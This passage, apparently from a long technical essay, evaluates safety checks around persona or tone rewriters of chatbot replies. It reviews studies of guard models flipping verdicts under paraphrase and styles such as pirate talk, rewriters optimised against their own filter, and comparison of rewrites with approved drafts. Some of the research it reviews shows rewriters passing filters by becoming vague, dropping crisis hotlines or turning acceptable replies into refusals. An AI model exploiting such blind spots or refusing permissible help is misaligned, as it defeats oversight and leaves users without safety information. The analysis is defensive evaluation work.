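The headline averages are even further from what an operator would see. Pinneri and Louizos give Llama Guard 3 8B an average flip rate of 44.53 per cent, but this is the plain average of three group rates (50.00, 83.33 and 0.25), so a group with few texts counts as much as a large one. When they instead divided the originals at the 0.5 threshold, only 0.54 per cent of those that passed had a paraphrase that failed. That figure is more relevant to a check-then-rewrite pipeline, where only drafts that pass reach the rewriter.

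The averages can also improve without any change in the verdicts. Temperature scaling is a standard way to make a model's scores less extreme. It converts a score *p* to log-odds, divides by a constant *T*, and converts back:

$$\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *T* at 5, a score of 0.05 becomes about 0.36 and a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.64. Neither crosses 0.5, so both verdicts stay the same. But both texts are now in the ambiguous group, where the many stable, safe texts bring down the flip rate. For ShieldGemma 2B, this lowered the average from 34.99 to 1.00 per cent without changing any verdict.

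The high rates among confidently unsafe originals call for similar caution. These groups were probably small, given rates like 50.00, 60.00 and 75.00 per cent. There may also be a selection effect. If a guard occasionally gives a harmless sentence a very low score by accident, that sentence goes into the unsafe group, and most of its paraphrases score normally and count as flips.

Still, if even part of the effect is real, the same harmful content could pass or fail the upstream check depending on the draft's wording, which the first model chooses more or less by chance.

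### Shakespeare, lawyers and pirates

Ordinary paraphrases are a mild test because the prompt asked for the same tone and meaning. Pinneri and Louizos also had the answers rewritten in four strong styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. These rewrites are much closer to what a persona rewriter does.

Among originals that Llama Guard 3 8B had scored as confidently safe, the flip rate rose from 0.25 to 6.47 per cent. For Granite Guardian 8B it rose from 0.06 to 18.90 per cent, and for the 2B version it reached 49.44 per cent. If each set contained one rewrite in each of the four styles, the rate for a single rewrite would be between 1.6 and 6.5 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B, and between 4.7 and 18.9 per cent for Granite Guardian 8B.

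A high score on the draft was therefore little assurance that the verdict would stay the same after a rewrite in a strong style. This fits the earlier finding that the margin bound guarantees nothing once a rewrite moves the text far enough.

Some of these flips could be correct, since a small model writing pirate talk may well add something rude. A set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand avoids most of this problem. In one of them, a pirate declines to answer for fear he would "walk the plank of forbidden knowledge". Llama Guard 3 8B gave it an average safety score of 0.96 across many prompts. For at least one prompt, though, the pirate refusal scored 0.98 lower than a plain refusal, a change from almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe, even though neither refusal gives the user anything harmful.

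The guard reads the user's prompt along with the response, and a few prompts were enough to reverse its verdict on pirate refusals. An operator who looked only at the average would probably conclude that these refusals were fine. A test of a persona therefore has to cover many prompts as well as many replies.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then tried to train the guards to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. If the paraphrases score *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the target for the set is *p̂*, training reduces the average distance from the target:

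$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores, which makes the choice of target important. Using the mean as the target nearly eliminated flips, but it also shifted the guards toward labeling everything safe and slightly reduced their accuracy.

Their preferred target depends on which way the scores are skewed. To measure the skew, the program converts the scores to log-odds and compares the gap between the lower quartile and the median with the gap between the median and the upper quartile. The target is roughly the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, roughly the 75th if a few score much lower, and near the 40th, which is slightly cautious, if the scores are about symmetrical.

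Here are two invented sets:

| Scores in the set | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In the first set, two paraphrases look very safe and the other three look unsafe. The mean would train the guard to pass all five, while the skew-aware target trains it to flag them, which is the cautious choice.

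In the second set, the skew-aware target trains the guard to pass two paraphrases that it had scored as very unsafe. This corrects two false alarms if the content is harmless. But if the content is harmful and those two paraphrases made the harm easier to recognise, the guard learns to miss it in every paraphrase. The method assumes that the main cluster of scores is right, and the training data can't show whether it is.

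Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people had labelled for safety, rose by about 1 to 3 percentage points for five of the six guards and fell very slightly for the sixth. The average flip rate across the six guards fell from 36.08 to 14.90 per cent, although this average again gives each group equal weight. Among originals that failed the check, flips became less common for every guard.

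The picture is worse for originals that passed. In this table, the strong-style figures are for confidently safe originals, and the ordinary-paraphrase figures are for all originals that scored 0.5 or more:

| Guard model | Strong styles, before training | Strong styles, after | Ordinary paraphrases, before | Ordinary paraphrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.47% | 10.04% | 0.54% | 1.59% |
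| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13.26% | 17.04% | 1.29% | 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 18.90% | 26.85% | 1.48% | 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 49.44% | 30.29% | 4.28% | 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.69% | 3.97% | 1.09% | 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11.52% | 10.18% | 0.84% | 3.56% |

After training, flips on strong styles became more common for three guards and less common for the other three. Flips on ordinary paraphrases became more common for five of the six. One possible reason for the increases is that the cautious targets lower some safe texts' scores, leaving them closer to the threshold. Training also changes which originals count as safe, so the before and after figures cover slightly different sets of texts.

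The improvement among originals that failed would help little in a check-then-rewrite pipeline. The training did not succeed on the figures that matter most for such a pipeline, at least for Llama Guard.

Consistency is also of little use without accuracy. After training, ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell by nearly half, but its accuracy on the BeaverTails responses went from 47.73 per cent to 49.06 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

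### Were the paraphrases equivalent?

All these flip rates depend on the paraphrases meaning the same as the originals. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small, old model, both generated and filtered the machine-written paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were rated 4 or more. Requiring at least 98 per cent confidence raised this to 92 per cent, but the filter then accepted fewer than 7 per cent of all the pairs rated 4 or more. Its error rate was probably lower in the main experiment, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were rated that highly, while a model asked for a paraphrase should produce a good one more often than not.

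Some of the printed examples are still doubtful paraphrases. One set pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorised people in. Another pairs a statement that people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". Llama Guard scored the first version at 0.50 and the second at 0.02. The study treats that gap as a fault in the guard, but the first sentence is a formal statement about the law and the second is a familiar taunt aimed at immigrants. The two differ in tone, which Frege called colouring, and a guard that looks for hate speech should probably react to that difference.

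*Jagged Judges* (2026) also notes that paraphrases can subtly change meaning, and it tests nine recent models as judges with trivial changes to the text instead. These give cleaner evidence about the guard but less evidence about rewriting, because every tone rewriter also makes larger changes.

Style affects human labels too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of hate-speech training datasets. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. So people providing reference labels for a persona with a dialect may need to know which dialect they are reading.

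### Newer guards

All the guards in the two main studies date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test, which left each reply intact and added text around it. Additions that changed only the tone flipped 1.7 per cent of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed its verdicts no more often than when it was run again on the same text. These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than a real rewrite because it keeps all the original words.

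A guard can change its verdict even when a request's wording stays the same. Without a baseline for such changes, a researcher could easily attribute them to a rewrite's wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used a placebo that changed only the spaces in a request. One general-purpose model they tested, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7 per cent of its verdicts under the placebo.

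Their study covers 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given what the user asked for. They reworded the user's request in English in six ways, such as adding typos or making it terse or casual. After subtracting the placebo rate, they found that no general-purpose guard changed more than 1.4 per cent of its verdicts, averaged over the six rewordings. ShieldAgent, a guard built specifically to judge agents' actions, changed 3.5 per cent.

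Translation had a larger effect. ShieldAgent changed 12.1 per cent of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6 per cent under the placebo. When the request was in Amharic, the share of unsafe actions caught by Nemotron Nano 9B, a small guard, fell by 7.4 percentage points. No one on the team read the Swahili and Amharic translations, so they may contain errors.

These results only partly carry over to a tone rewriter, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request and left the action under judgment unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the steadiest guard, gave the same verdicts under every rewording and translation, but it also gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when they removed the request altogether. Its verdicts didn't depend on the request, so their stability is no evidence that they would be equally stable if someone reworded the text being judged.

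*Not Safe for All* (2026) changes the judged text, though the text is a prompt for an image generator. Rewriting prompts in some dialects substantially changed the safety filters' error rates, while a similar amount of random typos had little effect. Indian English also had little effect on at least one filter. The filters therefore seem to react to particular dialect features, and a designer can't assume that a result for one persona holds for another.

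The result may not hold for another guard either. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy in the judges' prompts. The verdict changed between pass and fail for 2.9 to 7.4 per cent of items, and these items were mostly different for each model. An operator who replaces the guard would have to test the personas again.

Operators can use the placebo, an extra space, in their own tests. They would score each draft that passed, the same draft with the extra space, and the rewrite. People would then read the rewrites whose verdict changed to see how many of the new flags are the guard's errors. They would also have to read a random sample of the rewrites whose verdict stayed the same, to look for harmful ones that the guard passed.

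## Does a second check after the rewrite solve the problem?

An operator can also run a safety check on the rewrite. This second check scores the text the user will read, so it may catch an insult that a persona added. But it often uses the same guard model, threshold and list of harms as the first check, so it is likely to repeat some of the same mistakes.

### How the loop works

With a second check, the system can ask for another rewrite whenever one is flagged. After a set number of failures, it blocks the message or sends a fixed reply. This ensures that any rewrite it sends has passed the check, but not that the rewrite is safe. If the check misses a harmful rewrite, the system sends it without trying again.

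In the invented example of 100,000 drafts, users received 471 harmful messages. The rewriter had made 291 of these harmful, and the other 180 came from harmful drafts that the upstream check had missed. Suppose that a re-check catches 90 per cent of the new harm. It would be optimistic to expect the same rate for the other 180, because a very similar check has already passed them once. If it catches only 20 per cent of those, the number of harmful messages left is

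$$291 \times 0.1 + 180 \times 0.8 \approx 29 + 144 = 173$$

The result depends heavily on how much the two checks' misses overlap:

| Share of earlier misses that the re-check catches | Earlier misses left | New harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the misses are independent) | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| 20% | 144 | 29 | 173 |
| 0% (the re-check repeats every miss) | 180 | 29 | 209 |

Even in the worst case, the second check removes more than half of the harmful messages. But at 20 per cent, more than four-fifths of the harmful messages that remain were already harmful before the rewrite.

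If the second check flags the rewrite, a check-then-rewrite pipeline can also send the original draft, which passed the first check and lacks only the style. This works well when the rewriter introduced the harm, but if the harm was already in the draft, the user still receives it. In the example, sending the draft would raise the total from 173 back to 209.

### The Microsoft and Goodfire study

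Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test of such a loop. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and made about half of them harmful. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial moderation service from Microsoft.

The study compares four configurations. The first three block whatever the filter flags and differ in whether the filter scores the user's input, the model's response or both. The fourth is the design described earlier, which rewrites a flagged response and re-checks it once. The study measures usefulness as the share of conversations in which the user sees a safe and relevant response, and harmful exposure as the share in which they see a harmful one.

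| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, for reference | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Input and response | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Response, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Rewriting recovered nearly all of the blocked conversations with no observed increase in harm. The filter flagged 120 responses, and the system replaced 37 with substantive rewrites and 83 with refusals that fitted the question. The re-check passed 117 of the new texts, and people labelled all 117 safe and relevant.

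Zero failures in 117 doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. The highest rate *p* that is compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{117} = 0.05$$

which gives about 2.5 per cent, or one harmful text in 40.

The task was also easier than it sounds, because most of the responses the rewriter received were already safe. The filter flagged only 16 of the benchmark's 46 harmful responses, along with 104 safe ones. Between 13 and 16 of the 117 texts replaced a harmful response. With so few cases, the rewriter could fail to remove harm as often as one time in six and still produce this result by luck.

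For a tone or persona rewriter, the more serious limitation is that the system rewrote only flagged responses and sent the 1,130 that passed to the user unchanged. The study therefore doesn't measure how often restyling a passed text makes it harmful, or how often a second check would detect the harm.

A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, with responses from GPT-5 and a different filter. Usefulness rose from 92.55 to 95.99 per cent and blocking fell from 4.07 to 0.50 per cent, while harmful exposure stayed at 0.62 per cent. The re-check flagged 28 of 230 new texts (12 per cent), compared with 3 of 120 (2.5 per cent) in the main test. Language models graded these results, and nobody validated their grades on responses or rewrites.

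### The responses that the filter never flagged

The 2.40 per cent exposure in the main test comes from 30 harmful responses that the filter passed. The same 30 get through with or without rewriting, because the rewriter works only on flagged text. This filter missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful responses, far more than the 10 per cent in the invented example.

The figures also suggest, roughly, that the two checks' misses overlap a little more than they would by chance. Of the 46 harmful responses, the response check missed 30, the input check let 16 through, and 12 got past both. If the misses were independent, about 10 would have got past both. On ToxicChat, 11 of 75 got past both, compared with an expected 7 or 8. In both cases, the input check stopped 60 to 70 per cent of the harmful responses that the response check had missed.

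A re-check is unlikely to do as well as the input check, which stopped so much harm partly because it blocked half of all conversations. A draft and its rewrite should also be much more alike than a user's question and the model's answer, so the re-check is more likely to miss the same harms as the first check. An operator can probably reduce this overlap by using a different guard model for the re-check, preferably one built with different training data and a different list of harms.

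A re-check can also miss harm in the rewrites. Hu and colleagues tried eleven designs for the rewriting stage and had a model grade the results. In five of the designs, one or two rewrites passed the re-check even though the grader labeled them harmful. The grader may have been wrong about some of these, but agreement between the filter and the rewriter doesn't prove that either is right.

### Rewrites that pass by saying less

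A rewriter can get past a filter by making a response vague. One user in the study asked about fetish dating apps. The original response named several apps and explained how they differ. The rewrite named none and referred only to "alternative lifestyles, personal growth, or community-based experiences". It kept some sensible advice about privacy and meeting in public, and people labelled it safe and relevant, but it no longer answered most of the question.

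In another case, a user claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are less intelligent. The original response refuted this and explained how education, discrimination and history affect success. The filter flagged it, and the system replaced it with a short statement that the request violated its policy on stereotypes and a suggestion to look at reliable data. Both versions are safe, but the replacement doesn't explain why the claim is false.

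Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 of the new texts. The refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326 in the responses they replaced, and the substantive rewrites averaged 248, down from 382. In some conversations related to self-harm, the new text left out a hotline or other crisis resources that the original response had included. The records don't show how many conversations could have lost this information, so the rate of loss is unknown.

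A second check is as bad at catching this omission as it is at catching others. Removing a passage about suicide along with the number could even lower the harm score. The system in this study omitted the number even though its purpose was safety. A persona rewriter may be more likely to omit it because it has a different purpose, so an operator should test for the number separately, using an exact search like the one described earlier.

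### Optimising a rewriter against its filter

The vagueness is partly a product of how the developers wrote the rewriter's instructions. They used a program that repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. In the public version of the system, the score for a rewrite was

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{passes filter} + 0.3 \times \text{relevance} + 0.1 \times \text{harmlessness}$$

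A separate judge supplied the harmlessness score. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a fully relevant rewrite that passes the filter scores at least 0.9, even with a harmlessness score of 0. An equally relevant and completely harmless rewrite that the filter wrongly flags scores only 0.4. Hu and colleagues added heavy penalties for empty answers, hidden refusals and reliably harmful outputs, which greatly lowers the score in the first case. But the penalty for harm applies only when the judge detects it, and no part of the score rewards keeping a crisis line.

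Retries put a milder form of the same pressure on the system, even if nobody trains the rewriter. Suppose that a rewriter is struggling with a difficult draft. On each attempt it has a 5 per cent chance of producing a safe text that passes, a 5 per cent chance of a harmful text that passes, and a 90 per cent chance of a text that the filter flags. With one attempt, the user has a 5 per cent chance of receiving a harmful text. With *n* independent attempts, the chance is

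$$0.05 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

That is about 14 per cent for three attempts and 33 per cent for ten. The loop stops at the first text that passes, so each retry is another chance for the filter to miss a problem. The effect is tiny for easy drafts because the first attempt nearly always passes. A low limit on retries, followed by the block or fixed reply, has little downside and avoids the worst of this.

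### When the checker trains the rewriter

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, built a loop that allows several attempts. Its check, called the assessor, stores each safety policy as a set of eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. It converts the user's question and the response into a list of 256 numbers, *z*, scaled to length 1. The score for policy *p* measures how much of *z* lies along that policy's directions:

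$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

The columns of *U*<sub>p</sub> are the eight directions, which are at right angles to one another. The score is 1 if *z* lies in the space they span and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. In two dimensions, for example, if *z* is (0.8, 0.6) and a policy has a single direction along the first axis, the score is 0.8², or 0.64.

The assessor reduces the scores for all the policies to seven summary numbers and uses them to reach a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", the rewriter receives the question, the response and the descriptions of the policies with the highest scores. The assessor then scores the new text. If the text still looks unsafe, the rewriter gets the policies that now score highest and tries again. If the last permitted attempt fails, the user receives a fixed refusal.

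After one rewrite, 99.1 per cent of the flagged responses passed. After three, at least 99.9 per cent had.

Those figures are partly circular, because the assessor also chose the rewriter's training data. First, the rewriter produced several versions of each flagged response, and the assessor selected the one it rated safe with the highest confidence as the training example. Then the rewriter produced new versions, and the assessor sorted them into preferred and rejected for direct preference optimisation, the method that Zhu used for character dialogue. If the assessor wrongly classifies some kind of harm as safe, this training can teach the rewriter to produce it, and the re-check will then pass it. The 99.1 per cent therefore measures how well the rewriter learned to produce text that the assessor classifies as safe.

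The assessor is good but far from perfect. A version that covered all five test datasets averaged an F1 score of 88.0 for finding unsafe original responses, but scored 75.7 on WildGuardMix, its hardest dataset.

Bei and colleagues had two other models, o3 and GPT-5.2, score single rewrites from 1 to 4 so that the ratings didn't depend on the assessor. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 for safety and for keeping legitimate information. If the user had asked for anything that could safely be given, the rewrite also had to score at least 3 for helpfulness.

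| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, without this training | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, a larger model | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with GPT-4o as its teacher | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with the assessor as its teacher | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

These ratings ease the concern about circularity. Every score is a whole number, so an average of 3.98 means no more than about 2.5 per cent of the safety scores were below 4. The rewriter had apparently learned to produce text that other models also rate as safe.

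But 23.2 per cent of the rewrites were not good overall, although nearly all of them passed the assessor. The judges were also told to assess how well the rewrite resolved the violations in the original response, which is better suited to measuring the removal of harm than to detecting a new kind of harm that the rewriter introduced. Both judges are language models too, and may miss some of the same problems as the assessor.

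### Rewriting replies that were already acceptable

Both of these systems rewrite only text that a check has flagged. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested rewriting all text, flagged or not, which makes it the closest of these tests to a persona rewriter. Its system revises chatbot replies for teenagers, targeting both unsafe replies and refusals, on the reasoning that a bare refusal can harm a young person looking for help.

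Four models answered 513 prompts, which gave 2,052 replies. Llama Guard labelled 25 of them unsafe, and another 237 were refusals, which left 1,790 acceptable replies. An and colleagues compared rewriting only the 262 problem replies with rewriting all of them:

| | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 25 | 239 |
| After rewriting only the problem replies | 8 | 77 |
| After rewriting every reply | 15 | 187 |

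(The 239 presumably includes two replies that were both unsafe and refusals.)

Rewriting every reply left more problems than rewriting selectively. If the 262 problem replies turned out equally well under both methods, the differences must come from the 1,790 acceptable ones. Seven of those (0.4 per cent) would have become unsafe, and 110 (6.1 per cent) would have become refusals. The 0.4 per cent happens to be close to the invented value of 0.3 per cent for *a*, the harm-introduction rate.

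The assumption may not hold exactly, because a model rarely rewrites the same text the same way twice. The results for GPT-OSS-20B give a firmer minimum. Only 6 of its 513 replies were problems before rewriting. After the system rewrote them all, 31 were refusals, so at least 25 acceptable replies must have become refusals. Other models reacted differently. For example, refusals from Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 18.52 per cent to 0.97 per cent, even when the system rewrote every reply.

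The 0.4 per cent is weak evidence about *a* because it rests on seven cases judged by Llama Guard, which may have changed its label on some texts that were still harmless. The system also instructed the rewriter to reduce risk and add guidance, and an instruction to sound like a pirate might lead to a higher rate.

The experiment supports a second check, because this system sent its rewrites without one. When it rewrote only the 262 problem replies, 85 were still unsafe or refusals. Running Llama Guard again would have caught the eight unsafe ones. It would probably have passed most of the refusals, since a refusal contains nothing harmful. If an acceptable reply tells a teenager not to mix two drugs and the rewriter turns it into "I can't help with that", the warning is lost and the new reply contains nothing for a safety filter to flag.

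### Delay and streaming

Re-checking adds more time on average in a tone pipeline than in the system Hu and colleagues tested, because a tone pipeline rewrites every message. They rewrote only 9.6 per cent of responses, so an average rewriting time of 0.467 seconds added 0.045 seconds per conversation. A tone rewriter of the same speed would add the full 0.467 seconds to every message, and the re-check, which was slower than the rewrite, would also run every time.

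Some rewrites take much longer than average. In the public version of the system, half took less than 0.47 seconds, but one in ten took more than 3.8. The choice of components affects the delay even more. When a large language model decided whether to rewrite or refuse and which topic the question belonged to, the whole stage took 13.8 seconds on average. Small classifiers running on the rewriter's own activations made the same decisions in 0.056 seconds. A tone rewriter usually has one fixed style, so it doesn't need this step.

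The greater inconvenience may be the loss of streaming. Chatbots normally show each word as the model generates it, which makes a slow answer feel fast. A system that re-checks the complete text must either hold it back until the check finishes or show it as it arrives and withdraw it if the check flags it. If it withdraws the text, the user may already have read the harmful part. Hu and colleagues point out that when a system also takes actions, such as sending emails, a check on the response may come after the action.

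A guard that scores text token by token, like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0*, can stop a stream partway. This works for insults and dangerous instructions, which the guard can flag as they appear. But the guard can't detect that the rewriter has dropped a warning until the message ends, because the warning could still be in the next sentence.

### Controlling the text while the model writes it

Developers can also try to prevent harm during generation so that they don't have to repair a finished text. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about pictures. The picture matters because "How do I run faster?" is harmless beside a photograph of a park but worrying beside one of a cliff edge.

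Their method changes the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. It runs the model once with the real picture, *v*, and once with a copy, *ṽ*, that random noise has made hard to recognise. It then subtracts a multiple of the second set of scores from the first:

$$z' = z(v) - \alpha\, z(\tilde{v})$$

This favours words that depend on what the picture shows. A separate model classifies the question and picture as safe or unsafe. If they are unsafe, the program adds a constant λ to the scores of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry". If they are safe, it subtracts a constant from those scores. It does this only for about the first five tokens, because the opening words usually determine whether the model will help or refuse.

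Adding λ to a token's score multiplies its odds by *e*<sup>λ</sup>. If λ were 2, a value invented for this example, a refusal token's probability would rise from 10 per cent to about 45 per cent. This makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

On Qwen3-VL-32B, the method raised correct responses from 12.8 to 37.0 per cent on questions that the picture made unsafe, and cut refusals of harmless questions from 23.7 to 6.3 per cent. Few methods improve both, but the model still responded wrongly to nearly two-thirds of the unsafe questions.

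This approach has a practical advantage over rewriting and re-checking: the system can stream the answer once the separate model has given its verdict, because the program adjusts each token before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues report a total running time of 1.15 to 1.24 times that of ordinary generation. However, like other guided decoding, the approach needs the model's token scores, while a re-check works with any rewriter.

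The two methods also catch different errors. The separate model judges the question and the picture before an answer exists, so it can't detect a mistake in the answer, such as a tone rewriter weakening a warning in its last sentence. The adjustment wouldn't prevent that mistake either, because it ends after a few tokens. A designer who controls the rewriter's decoding therefore still has a reason to check its output.

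### Is the upstream check still worth running?

An operator might save time and money by dropping the upstream check if the re-check covers the text the user reads. In the invented example, the rewriter would then produce 2,094 harmful texts from all 100,000 drafts, and a final check that caught 90 per cent of them would leave 209. With both checks, 173 would remain if the re-check catches 20 per cent of the earlier misses, or 47 if the two checks' misses are independent. The upstream check prevents between 36 and 162 harmful messages, but it also wrongly flags 980 safe drafts.

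Running both checks isn't worthwhile if they nearly always agree. Production data from Hu and colleagues suggest that an earlier check can add very little. They replayed 150,454 real inputs with and without the input check. Dropping it reduced blocked conversations by 23 per cent. The share of harmful responses among those shown rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0798 per cent, about two extra harmful responses in the whole sample. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so the harm labels are automatic. The study also tested a check on inputs, which isn't the same as a check on a draft.

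The upstream check is more useful when the rewriter's style makes harm harder to detect, as stories did for most of the classifiers that Eiras and colleagues tested. Suppose that a storytelling style lowers the final check's catch rate from 90 to 70 per cent. The final check alone would then miss about 628 harmful messages. Adding an upstream check on the plain drafts would reduce that to at most 267, even if the final check missed every harmful message that the upstream check missed.

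With approved templates, the check before the rewrite takes almost no time per message, which leaves the operator time for a second check afterward. But running both checks doesn't help with the sleeping-medicine message, because the original "do not take it with alcohol" and the rewritten "best not mixed with a nightcap" can each pass a filter that checks them separately.

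## What does comparing the rewrite with the approved draft add?

Comparing the rewrite with the approved draft tests whether the meaning has changed. Neither the upstream check of the draft nor the re-check of the rewrite does this, because each scores only one text. The comparison can therefore find faults that even a perfectly accurate check of the rewrite alone would miss.

Suppose the approved draft for the sleeping medicine includes the warning about alcohol. A second medicine is safe with alcohol, so its approved draft says only, "This medicine can help some adults sleep." A rewriter turns both drafts into "Sweet dreams! This medicine can help some adults sleep." A check that scores only the final text has to give both rewrites the same verdict, even though the first has lost a warning.

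Comparing the rewrite with the approved draft also helps reveal strengthened claims. "This will have you sleeping soundly" could be true of some medicines, and the sentence alone doesn't show that it is false of this one. The comparison shows that the approved draft made only a weaker claim.

### Counting shared words

The simplest comparison is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 to 1. Here are the scores for four rewrites of "This medicine can help some adults sleep. Do not take it with alcohol."

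| Rewrite | Effect | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| "This medicine can help some adults sleep. Do take it with alcohol." | Reverses the warning | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| "This medicine can help some adults sleep." | Drops the warning | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| "Hello, night owl! This medicine can help some grown-ups nod off. Never have it with alcohol." | Keeps the meaning | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| "This little helper will have you sleeping soundly! Best not mixed with a nightcap." | Exaggerates the benefit and weakens the warning | 3/24 = 0.13 |

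If the program required a score of at least 0.3, it would stop the nightcap version but pass the two that lose the warning. If it required 0.6, it would pass only the rewrite that tells people to take the medicine with alcohol.

The example is invented, but the pattern is common. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while rephrasing it faithfully can change nearly every word. In the test sentences that Frias (2026) wrote for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for complete, faithful restatements. Word overlap is still useful for checking that exact text, such as a phone number, survives the rewrite.

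### Comparing embeddings

Many developers compare embeddings instead, and accept a rewrite if the cosine similarity is above a cutoff. Zhu and *StyleRec* both used 0.75. Embeddings can capture the similarity between "grown-ups" and "adults", but they often place opposites close together too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to how embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants differed by two words and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

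Frias audited a working "drift guard", a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm when its similarity to the original falls below 0.60. It raised no alarms for the 15 faithful rewrites or the 56 edits that broke the meaning. One of those edits changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

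A different cutoff wouldn't have fixed the guard. Frias calculated how often the guard rated a harmful edit as a bigger change than a faithful rewrite, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For edits that turned "must" into "should", the figure was 0 in one set of texts and 0.125 in another. Any cutoff strict enough to catch those edits would also have rejected most or all of the faithful rewrites. Changing "do not" to "best not" is the same kind of edit, so this method would be a poor way to protect the warning about alcohol.

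Better embeddings help somewhat. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two of nine configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90. But no single cutoff worked well both for rewrites that changed the wording lightly and for those that changed it heavily. His test sets were small, one person labelled them, and he audited only one deployed guard in full, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

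### Testing entailment both ways

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers train models to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means neither. A common definition of equivalence, used for example in *Propaganda AI* (2025), requires entailment in both directions:

$$x \equiv y \iff (x \Rightarrow y) \ \text{and}\ (y \Rightarrow x)$$

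The designer first has to turn the order "Do not take it with alcohol" into a statement, "You must not take it with alcohol."

The nightcap version needs both tests because it exaggerates what the draft promises and weakens its warning. Testing from draft to rewrite catches the exaggeration, and testing from rewrite to draft catches the weakened warning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same argument about translating mathematics into formal notation, where testing in only one direction misses either statements that are too strong or statements that are too weak, depending on the direction.

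The two-way test is strict about extra detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) applies it to 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the year of *The Origin of Species*. The entailment model gave these pairs an average score of only 0.291 out of 1. This strictness is a fault when grading quiz answers, but it is partly useful when text is rewritten after a safety check, because nobody approved the extra detail. The drawback is that the test would flag many rewrites in a chatty persona.

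A designer might therefore relax the rule. *BALAR* (2026) accepts a pair if at least one direction is an entailment and neither is a contradiction, so that answers can omit minor details. But the draft entails "This medicine can help some adults sleep", so this rule accepts the version with no warning. The result also depends on how the program divides the text. The rule rejects the nightcap version as a whole because neither message entails the other, but if the program compares one sentence at a time, it accepts both sentences because each pair has an entailment in one direction.

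The argument so far assumes a model that recognises entailment perfectly. When Frias replaced the embeddings with an entailment model, the model scored 0.831 on the first set of texts and 0.533, close to chance, on the set written separately. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes typical errors, including treating reported speech as fact. A model that makes this error might accept "Killjoys say you must never take it with alcohol" as preserving the warning.

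### Looking for each claim

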